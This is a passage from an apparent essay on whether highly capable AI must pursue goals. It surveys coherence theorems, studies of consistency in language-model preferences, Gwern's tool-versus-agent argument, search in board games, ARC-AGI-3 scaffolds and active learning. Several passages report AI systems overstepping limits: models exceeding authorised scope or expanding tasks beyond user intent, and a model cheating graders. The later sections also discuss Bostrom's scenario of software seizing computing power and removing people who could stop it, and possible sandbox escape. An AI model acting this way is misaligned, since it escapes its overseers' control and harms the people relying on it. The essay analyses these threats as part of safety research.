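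This is a money pump. Going round the loop is a dominated strategy, meaning that some alternative is better in a respect the system cares about and worse in none. If the system had refused the first swap, it would have the same licence and three more dollars. If people could notice a loss like this, a much smarter system could too, so a superintelligence should at least look consistent to us.

A system without such loops can rank outcomes, but most real choices also involve chance. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern dealt with these in a theorem from the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has four assumptions:

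- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the system either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other probability between 0 and 1.
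- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then X with a small enough risk of Z is still better than Y, and Z with a small enough chance of X is still worse than Y.

A system meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function $U$ such that it finds lottery $L$ at least as good as lottery $M$ exactly when

$$\sum_i p_i\,U(o_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i\,U(o_i)$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of outcome $o_i$ under $L$ and $M$. Suppose a strong drug has a utility of 1, a mild drug 0.6 and no drug 0. The system will trade a guaranteed mild drug for a 70% chance of the strong one, because 0.7 is more than 0.6, but not for a 50% chance.

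### Systems that can't compare everything

The theorem describes systems that meet the four conditions, but it doesn't show that a system that breaks one of them will lose anything. The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes this objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), which reviews the results that safety researchers usually cite. Savage's theorem has the same form as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, except that it also derives the system's probabilities from its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Dutch book arguments show that someone can make a sure profit from a bettor whose probabilities are inconsistent, so these arguments constrain beliefs but not preferences.

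Thornley focuses on completeness. Someone who has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If the dollar makes no difference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete. No utility function can represent such preferences, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal, which means indifference, or unequal, which means a preference.

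A dealer can try to exploit a gap in a system's preferences. Suppose the system has licence A and has no preference between A and B, or between B and A minus a dollar. It might swap A for B, then B for A minus a dollar, and end up a dollar worse off. To avoid this, Thornley proposes that the system never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping A for B, it would then refuse A minus a dollar and keep B. Thornley proves that following this rule never requires the system to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

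The result also weakens the case for the other three assumptions, transitivity, independence and continuity. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four assumptions, but his arguments for these three assume that preferences are complete.

Some readers reply that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that any result linking avoiding some loss to some kind of consistency should count, but this is mostly a dispute about a label. A more substantial worry is that the rule makes the system act like a maximiser after all, because once it has given up A, it treats B as better than A minus a dollar. However, if nobody had offered it A, it might have chosen A minus a dollar over B. Its choices depend on its past offers, so no single ranking of the licences predicts them.

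### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raises a different problem in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Even if a system does maximise expected utility, almost nothing follows about what it will do, because one can write a utility function for any behaviour:

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the system would take action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

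By this measure, a robot that only twitches gets the highest possible utility at every step, and so does a system that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". Neither seems to be pursuing a goal, and it is hard to say what it would mean to exploit them.

The construction works because it attaches utility to whole histories, including the system's own actions. If utility could depend only on the state of the world, such as the licences and dollars the system has, maximising it would rule out much more behaviour. The theorem doesn't require this limit. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) adds that preferences over actions can make a system safer, and that in theory there is no limit to how competitive such systems can be. For example, a drug-research system could have one preference for finding a successful drug and another for getting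 a chemist's approval for every order.

A common reply to Shah is that training would never produce the twitching robot, because developers score systems on their results, and a system that keeps paying to return to where it started scores badly. Shah agrees that nobody would build the robot. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on how people train AI, so it supports the tendency claim and not the necessity claim, which needs goals to follow from intelligence alone. Shah's counterexample is a system that internally predicts the future very accurately, but whose predictions have no effect on its actions. It would be useless as an agent, but if the chemists could read its forecasts, they would have most of what they wanted from their question-answering system.

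### Pressure towards consistency

Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that consistency changes which behaviours are likely, even though it doesn't logically exclude any. In her example, an assistant signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then saves a dollar by agreeing to evening visits only. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. One could invent a utility function that favours this sequence, but if the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it is working against itself and has a reason to change.

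An observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system is consistent. Grace compares two parked cars. The couple in one is happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second car will probably drive off once its couple settles the argument.

She describes three sources of pressure: the system may correct its own preferences, its developers may correct them, or more consistent systems may outcompete it. She expects a corrected system to resemble the original but waste less. If it treats a red ball as worth anywhere between 10 and 15 blue ones, it will more likely settle on 12 than start wanting a peculiar sequence of balls. Wasting less makes it more effective at pursuing what it already wanted, and so more goal-directed.

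Grace doesn't estimate how strong the pressure is, but she notes that it hasn't made people consistent in hundreds of thousands of years. She also concedes that the argument may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences.

That concession covers the question-answering drug system, which makes no swaps and holds no licences, so a dealer has nothing to exploit. Its probabilities can still be inconsistent. If it assigns a 70% chance to a molecule being toxic and a 40% chance to it not being toxic, someone who bought a bet with a $1 payout on each outcome at those prices would pay $1.10 and get back only $1. Fixing this makes the system a better predictor without giving it a goal. Grace suggests that the makers' preferences could create similar pressure, since chemists would want to repair a system that advised them to trade in circles. The repair would make its advice fit their goals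 without requiring the system to have goals of its own.

The argument still supports a conditional claim, that a system will probably become more consistent and more effective if it already has preferences about outcomes and can revise them, or if others select it for its results. This gives some support to the tendency claim, but no reason to think a capable system must have preferences in the first place. Bales similarly suggests in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that working out what goals, if any, an advanced AI is likely to develop may matter more than a formal model of how it makes decisions.

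### A world model inside every general agent

Another theorem assumes only that a system is competent, without requiring consistent preferences. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can work out how a sufficiently general agent's environment behaves from the choices the agent makes when given different goals.

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules never change, every state can be reached from every other, and the agent can see the environment's full state. The agent is a fixed rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a set series of steps or find an engineer. The depth $n$ of a goal is the largest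 number of sub-goals in any one sequence.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. Let $P_{ss'}(a)$ be the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For $n$ greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ that satisfies

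$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to give the agent goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways and see which it chooses. Suppose a laboratory robot's synthesis step works 70% of the time. The goal is to run the step 50 times and get either at most 20 successes or more than 20, and the agent has to commit to one of these with its first action. A competent agent commits to more than 20. The researcher then raises the threshold until the agent switches to "at most", which happens at about 35. Dividing 35 by 50 recovers the 70% success rate from the agent's choices alone.

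At this probability, with $\delta$ at 0.1, the bound guarantees an estimate within 9.7 percentage points for goals of depth 51, and within 4.8 points for goals of depth 201. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. It may still know little about rare events, because the bound allows errors that are large relative to small probabilities.

Richens and colleagues also proved that agents which aim only at the result of their next action don't need such a model. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices give no useful information about the probabilities. This doesn't mean that a next-word predictor lacks a world model, because the result is about what can be inferred from choices, and a predictor outputs probabilities directly.

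They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Savage's theorem can assign beliefs and a utility function even to a system that acts at random, which is close to Shah's complaint. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by recovering the environment's true probabilities. But they prove only that the agent's choices contain this information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their environment is also simpler than a real laboratory, where researchers can't observe everything or recover a used-up sample. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends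 the result to partly observable environments, agents that act partly at random, and less general agents.

The theorem shows that a general agent must learn a world model, but the converse doesn't follow. AIXI without its planner, for example, has an excellent model and no goals, which is consistent with the theorem. The theorem also leaves open whether developers can build a predictor that never learns to pursue goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder, which suggests that a predictor takes less work to build. But this compares only what the two systems must know, not the resources they need to learn it.

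### Whether models' preferences become more consistent

If Grace is right, more capable systems should have more consistent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, switching the order of the options. They then fitted a utility with an average $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ to each outcome. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, one divides the gap between their averages by their combined spread:

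$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The chance that the model chooses $x$ is then the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a loop like the one with the three licences, compared with 25% if a coin toss decided each pair. The utility that larger models assigned to a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. GPT-4o's rankings stayed similar across seven languages, different wordings and long stretches of unrelated software text.

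Some of the preferences were ones that no developer is likely to have chosen. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which someone had reversed the models' strongest preferences, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

The study is better evidence of a consistent ranking than of a goal. Each model had to answer "A" or "B", so it could not express a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but Thornley's test for such a gap would be to improve one option slightly and see whether the model then prefers it. The questions also measure stated preferences, and a system could rank 500 outcomes consistently without doing anything to bring them about. Larger models had more similar rankings,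 and Mazeika and colleagues suspect the cause is overlapping training text. A predictor that got better at imitating one consistent character would produce much the same pattern.

### Whether errors become more systematic

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes instead. If capable models were becoming steady pursuers of a wrong goal, their mistakes should point in the same direction every time. They put the same questions to the same model at least 30 times each and split its error into two parts:

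$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Suppose the right answer is 50. A model that always outputs 54 has a squared error of 16, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 46 half the time and 54 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it is variance, so its incoherence is 1. The study adapted this split between bias and variance to multiple-choice questions and software tests. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

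Incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among attempts at the same question, longer attempts were more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

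Averaging ten answers cuts the variance to about a tenth of that of a single answer and leaves the bias unchanged. But a system that acts in the world often can't undo an action and try again. The study concludes that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that the study shifts from a technical meaning of "incoherence" to the everyday one. In reply, one of the study's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the conclusion, because a plausible explanation unrelated to the models would fit the results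 equally well.

The measure is also a ratio, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If squared bias falls from 12 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 3, the total error drops from 16 to 4, but incoherence rises from 25% to 75%. And a model that doesn't know the answer to a hard question may guess differently each time, which shows ignorance but is weak evidence about its goals.

The findings don't contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, since a model can rank short descriptions consistently and still behave inconsistently during a long task. They do count against the idea that greater capability automatically makes a system optimise more reliably. Hägele and colleagues argue that very few of the ways a complex system could behave amount to optimising a fixed goal, so developers should expect to work hard to get one that does. But they chose tasks with clear right answers,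 where they think training had rewarded roughly the right thing. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they worry that systematic error will dominate as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests may be an early case, since a model that has learned to exploit its graders repeats the same kind of mistake.

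## Choosing how to spend computation

None of these theorems shows that a capable system must have goals, but agents could still be the more efficient route to intelligence. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is the fullest argument that they are. Half of it is economic, arguing that people would rather have a task done for them than get good advice on how to do it. The other half argues that agents will also be better than tools at pure thinking, because the methods that learn to choose actions in the world can also learn to choose what to calculate, what data to learn from and how to design a better network.

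Gwern finds such choices at five levels:

| Level | What the system chooses | In the drug project |
|---|---|---|
| Within a calculation | Which information to use, how long to calculate, which memory or tool to consult | It spends longer on a molecule whose toxicity is unclear |
| Within training | Which stored examples to learn from next, how much to adjust the network | It practises on the molecules it misjudges |
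| Over data | Which new data to ask for | It asks the chemists for the most informative measurement |
| Over design | The network's size, structure and training settings | It tries several networks and keeps the best |
| In the world | Which actions to take and learn from | It runs experiments itself |

Gwern also offers a short proof. An agent can decline to act, and an agent that does nothing except answer questions behaves exactly like a tool. The set of possible agents $\mathcal{A}$ therefore includes the whole set of possible tools $\mathcal{T}$, and the best member of a set can't be worse than the best member of a smaller set inside it:

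$$\mathcal{T} \subseteq \mathcal{A} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{\pi \in \mathcal{A}} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \mathcal{T}} V(\pi)$$

Here $V(\pi)$ measures how well system $\pi$ performs.

The proof is valid, but it compares the best possible systems, and developers have to work with whatever their training produces. Gwern therefore adds two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where action doesn't help. Where action does help, the agent needs a long enough horizon to make up for the resources it uses in exploring. Suppose a drug-research agent uses 60 tests to learn which preliminary checks are worth running, and then saves three tests on every molecule. It needs 20 molecules to make up for those 60 tests. If the project has only 12, the chemists would do better with a tool that follows a fixed routine.

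The proof also allows a tie, since "at least as good" includes "equally good". Gwern acknowledges that a reader could accept it and still hold that tools are just as intelligent as agents. The case for a real advantage therefore rests on examples. Gwern grants that agents are harder to build and can take much more computation to train. Their sample efficiency can be better or worse, because one component may learn from fewer examples while the system uses up data learning to control another. But Gwern also writes that agents can get better results with less data and less computation, so lower efficiency may occur in a particular design but is not a general rule. Gwern claims more firmly that agents eventually reach a higher level, and that their lead probably grows as computers get bigger and tasks get harder.

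### Attention and knowing when to stop

The choices within a single calculation are the furthest from laboratories and robots, so they are a good test of how much agency better thinking requires. One of them is attention. When a language model reads a chemist's notes, some earlier words matter more than others for predicting the next one. An attention mechanism gives each earlier word $i$ a score $s_i$ and turns the scores into weights:

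$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Scores of 3, 1 and 0 become weights of 84%, 11% and 4%, and the network combines information from the three words in roughly those proportions. Gwern counts this as a kind of action because the network selects what to look at. He credits the technique with large improvements in translation and image recognition.

But nearly every modern language model uses attention, including models trained only to predict text. Ordinary gradient descent trains the network to score the words, and the scores don't depend on what people will do with the output. If attention makes a system an agent, almost every tool AI anyone would now build is also an agent, and the claim that agents beat tools no longer helps a developer choose between them.

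A network can also choose how long to calculate. Some networks repeat a step of calculation and can stop early on easy questions. If developers penalise such a network only for errors, it will use every step available, so they add a charge $c$ for each of the $n$ steps:

$$\text{penalty} = \text{error} + c\,n$$

Suppose each step halves the error, and a step is worthwhile only if it removes more error than $c$, which is 0.03. An easy molecule with a starting error of 0.08 gets one step, which removes 0.04, but not a second, which would remove only 0.02. A hard molecule with a starting error of 0.64 gets four steps. Both finish with an error of 0.04. If nine molecules in ten are easy, the network averages 1.3 steps per molecule. A network that uses the same number of steps for every molecule would need four to do as well on the hard ones.

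That cuts the calculation by two-thirds with very little agency. The network balances the benefit of another step against a penalty for taking it, which is a very limited form of goal pursuit. People set the penalty, and Gwern notes that the right penalty depends on the price of hardware and how much they value the results. Gwern even applies the word "agent" to a numerical solver that repeats a calculation until it is accurate enough, though engineers would normally call that a subroutine.

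A small amount of choice can have a large effect. If jobs arriving at a group of $n$ computers each join a random queue, the longest expected delay grows roughly as $\log n / \log\log n$. If each job instead joins the shorter of two randomly chosen queues, the delay grows only as $\log\log n$. Comparing three or more queues adds little further improvement. Gwern uses this result to show how much choosing can improve a system. It supports that point, but the rule is simple enough to fit in a line of code.

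### Search in board games

Search is a more ambitious way to spend computation. A game-playing program looks at a move, the likely replies and its own answers to them, and uses a neural network to evaluate the resulting positions. AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero use Monte Carlo tree search, which extends the tree of possible moves a little at a time and spends most of its computation on the lines that look best so far.

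In 2017 DeepMind reported how much this added to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned Go by playing against itself. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network alone, which chose moves without looking ahead, had a rating of 3,055. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should take this share of the points:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

By that formula the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

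Developers can get some of the same strength by training for longer. In experiments with AlphaZero-style programs for the board game Hex, published in 2021, Andy Jones found that a program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much computation for search. A developer who expects billions of questions should therefore put a lot of computation into training, while search makes more sense for a few hard questions.

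Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, removed search from play altogether. They collected 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict those estimates. To play, a short program gets the network's estimate for every legal move and picks the move with the highest one. This system reached a fast-chess rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

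It did less well against other programs. In a tournament among the programs, whose ratings use a separate scale from the human ones, the results were:

| Program | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method | 2418 | 2858 |
| The 2024 network | 2299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16, which labelled its training data | not tested | 2711 |

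The researchers tested two programs with and without search. Search added more than 400 rating points to each, enough for it to score over 90% against the same program without search. The comparison is rough because the programs differ in how they were trained and how much of the game's history they receive as input.

To produce the training data for the 2024 network, Stockfish made 15.3 billion estimates at 50 milliseconds each, which would take one engine about 24 years. The network can play without search only because Stockfish had already done an enormous amount of it. Ruoss and colleagues add that a network trained this way is unlikely to play much better than the engine it learned from, and that theirs is too slow for computer tournaments that limit calculation. A newer Leela network also depends on earlier search. It plays at grandmaster level without searching, according to *Tracing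 the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), but it learned from games played with search. Stockfish 17, which *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calls the strongest engine of its time, still searches.

A chess system can play without searching, but so far this hasn't been the most efficient way to get the best play. Something similar may be happening with language models. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that models that reason at length are already helping create better training data for their successors.

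The 2024 network sometimes drew or even lost games in which it was far ahead. In those positions several moves would all score close to 100%, and because the network had no record of its earlier moves, it could keep switching between winning plans. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%. A score that favoured quicker wins might also have solved much of the problem, since the training data gave a win in three moves and a win in ten the same score of 100%. The weakness may therefore not be strong evidence for Soares's argument that a system needs to hold on to a goal during long tasks.

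### Reasoning at answer time

Language models can spend extra computation by writing out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer. Every new word takes another pass through the network, so a longer chain of steps uses more computation. The text also stores partial results. A model can try one approach, find a contradiction and start again, which a single pass doesn't allow.

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the organisation ARC Prize launched in March 2026, shows how much this matters. It consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the aim by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. In early results, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% and Opus 4.7 only 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

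OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces part of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to the official scaffold, which threw away the model's private reasoning after each move and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game afresh at every turn. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. They estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

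ARC Prize later ran GPT-6 Astra on its private games with both kinds of scaffold. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one preserves its reasoning automatically and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
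|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard scaffold, going from low to maximum effort more than tripled the score and cut the cost by about a third, probably because the model planned its moves better and needed fewer of them. A little reasoning was worse than none in this scaffold. With the adapted scaffold, the score was close to the ceiling at every setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model did better with the adapted scaffold and no reasoning than with the standard scaffold and maximum reasoning.

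The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, also scored higher on the adapted setup (100%) than on the standard one (70.3%), according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepts that companies may use their own settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder. But much of the year's improvement came from the models themselves. On the standard setup, OpenAI's scores rose from under 1% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

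These results favour Gwern in that a system that spends more computation at the right moments does far better. But the largest gain came from using a fixed rule in place of one of the model's decisions. The standard scaffold lets the model decide what to remember, while the adapted one makes most of that decision in advance. Someone still has to decide what goes into a summary. OpenAI also trains its models under conditions like the adapted ones, so a model trained to manage its own notes might close the gap.

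Similarly, ARC Prize reports that another entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition got its best run with a setting that switched off all its extra machinery. Gwern's proof covers this case, because a design that can switch off its additions is never worse than the design without them, but in practice someone has to discover that they should be off.

Tools are another way to spend computation well. A language model that has to multiply two long numbers can work through the digits in text or send them to a calculator, which takes less computation and is more reliable. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a setup where it could write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. A fourth checked the predictions against what happened in the game.

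The efficiency gain applies to experience as well as computation. With the adapted scaffold and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in learning from few actions. Calculation had partly replaced trial and error, which would be valuable in a laboratory where each trial takes weeks. But the test can't show that a tool would have learned less from the same observations, because a tool doesn't act and so can't play the games unless a person makes the moves for it.

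### Whether controlling a calculation means having goals about the world

Gwern claims that any superintelligence will control its own computations. Even if that is right, it supports the important form of the claim that high intelligence requires agency only if a system that controls its own computations must also have goals about the outside world.

The argument that high intelligence requires agency starts from the fact that computation is part of the world and uses chips, electricity and time that other people could have used. Gwern sees layers rather than a hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, and thinks a system can do more when it can model and control more of those layers. For example, a drug-research system that can choose to think for another minute would often benefit from being able to rent more processors, and from being able to persuade the chemists to pay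 for them.

Gwern quotes an extreme case from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a programmer specifies only what counts as a solution and the software plans how to search for one. If the software is capable enough, its plan might start with acquiring more computing power and getting rid of people who could interrupt the search. It would do this because those people affect its chance of finding a solution, even though nobody gave it a goal about people. Bostrom adds that if tools will behave like this, it would be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers can more easily see its goals.

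OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a milder case, an evaluation in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and might go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A system can therefore overstep its limits to complete a task, but a more capable system need not do so. The improvement may be fragile, since Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra often expands its tasks beyond what users intended. Developers trained all of these models to act, so these results are poor evidence about a pure predictor.

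The opposing argument is that a choice about a calculation can depend entirely on the calculation. The test for agency in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. By that test, the network that decides how many steps to spend on each molecule has some agency over its own calculation, since a well-designed one would stop sooner if further steps no longer reduced its error. But it has no agency over anything the chemists do, because it would spend the same number of steps whatever they planned to do with the answer.

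Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents still holds in this form, because a tool's calculation can include decisions about where to search and when to stop. Yudkowsky expected such decisions to amount to original research on hard problems. Even if they do, the tool can make them using a criterion that refers only to the problem, such as whether a proof is valid or how far an estimate is from the measurement.

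Some of the options a system might choose from, such as taking another step, rereading a paragraph or running a program in a sealed computer, have almost no effect outside the machine beyond the electricity they use. Others, such as renting more processors or emailing the person who collected the data, affect the outside world. The system can choose Bostrom's plan only if options of the second kind are available, it can predict what they would achieve, and its criterion gives no weight to staying within its limits. Developers can remove those options and fix the computing budget in advance, so that a plan to buy more computation would be of no use to the system.

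This protection is weaker than it sounds for a superintelligence, which might find options that its developers didn't know they had left open, such as a flaw in the sealed computer. ARC Prize saw no evidence that GPT-6 Astra tried to break out of its sealed computer, but the model could win the games without doing so. A superintelligence would also need some reason to prefer an answer obtained through such an option, and it's unclear whether training that scores only the answer would supply one.

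A short list of options also has a drawback, because a sealed system can't look up a new paper or borrow a larger machine. Some evidence suggests that the drawback can be small. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that ran on a single graphics processor for nine hours with no internet connection. It tested its ideas about each game with short series of moves, and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, which Frieder credits to many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component. The winner on the competition's private games scored 72.56% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). However, a puzzle game contains everything needed to solve it, whereas a sealed system doing drug research would depend much more on the data people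 had given it.

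## Choosing which data to learn from

A drug-research system that chose its own measurements might need far fewer. Needing less data could save a lot of money, because people often have to label it by hand. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million labelled photographs. Labelling them took 48,940 workers in 167 countries more than two years.

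In passive learning, the learner gets labels for a random sample of examples. In active learning, it chooses which examples people will label or test, and can use each answer to choose the next example.

### Ten tests or a thousand

Suppose a compound is harmless below some dose and toxic above it, and chemists want to locate that threshold to within 0.001 on a dose scale from 0 to 1. A passive learner gets results from tests at random doses, which show only that the threshold lies between the highest harmless dose and the lowest toxic dose tested so far. About one random dose in a thousand falls in the last 0.001 below the threshold, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 tests.

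An active learner first tests a dose of 0.5. If that dose is toxic, the threshold must be lower, so it tests 0.25 next. Each test halves the remaining interval, so after ten tests it is 1/1024 wide.

If $\varepsilon$ is the error the chemists will accept, the passive learner needs about $1/\varepsilon$ labels and the active learner about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. Tightening the error from 0.001 to 0.000001 multiplies the number of random tests by 1,000 but adds only ten halvings. For larger sets of possible rules, the noise-free rates are roughly

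$$n_{\text{passive}} \approx \frac{d}{\varepsilon}, \qquad n_{\text{active}} \approx \theta\, d \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible combination. The disagreement coefficient $\theta$ measures how much of the data the remaining rules disagree about as they get closer to the correct one. The exponential saving requires one of the learner's rules to be correct and $\theta$ to stay bounded as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, which it does for thresholds and for some flat boundaries between two classes.

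*Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2012) proved that, without noise, almost any passive method can be turned into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels. The saving may be small, though. Suppose the toxic doses form a band that could be anywhere on the scale. Halving the range doesn't help until the learner has found a toxic dose. That can take about 100 tests if the band covers 1% of the scale and about 1,000 if it covers 0.1%, so active learning loses most of its advantage.

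*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) relates this difficulty to a "star number", which is roughly the number of points where one label could change while all the others stay the same. This number is two for thresholds and infinite for bands. Active learning needs clearly fewer labels than passive learning when the star number is much smaller than $d/\varepsilon$.

A learner that can make up its own test cases might find the rare class by trying extreme ones. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) shows that this works for flat boundaries without noise, but even an exponentially small amount of noise can make the extreme cases uninformative. The learner then has to search for the rare class among ordinary cases. A chemist who already knows of one toxic dose could make this search unnecessary by giving the learner that example.

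### Noise and wrong assumptions

The halving method still works with ordinary measurement errors. If each toxicity test has a 25% chance of being wrong, the chemists can run it 21 times at each dose and go with the majority. Ten halvings then take 210 tests, and all ten majorities are correct about 94% of the time. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, explain that the saving remains exponential whenever the chance of a wrong label stays below some limit under one half and the best possible rule is among those the learner considers.

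Without such a limit, the saving can disappear. In a simple case based on their example, a single molecule tests toxic either 51% or 49% of the time. Deciding which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tests, or 10,000 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Choosing doesn't help, because there is nothing else to test. Real dose tests can behave like this near the threshold, where a slightly higher dose harms only slightly more cells.

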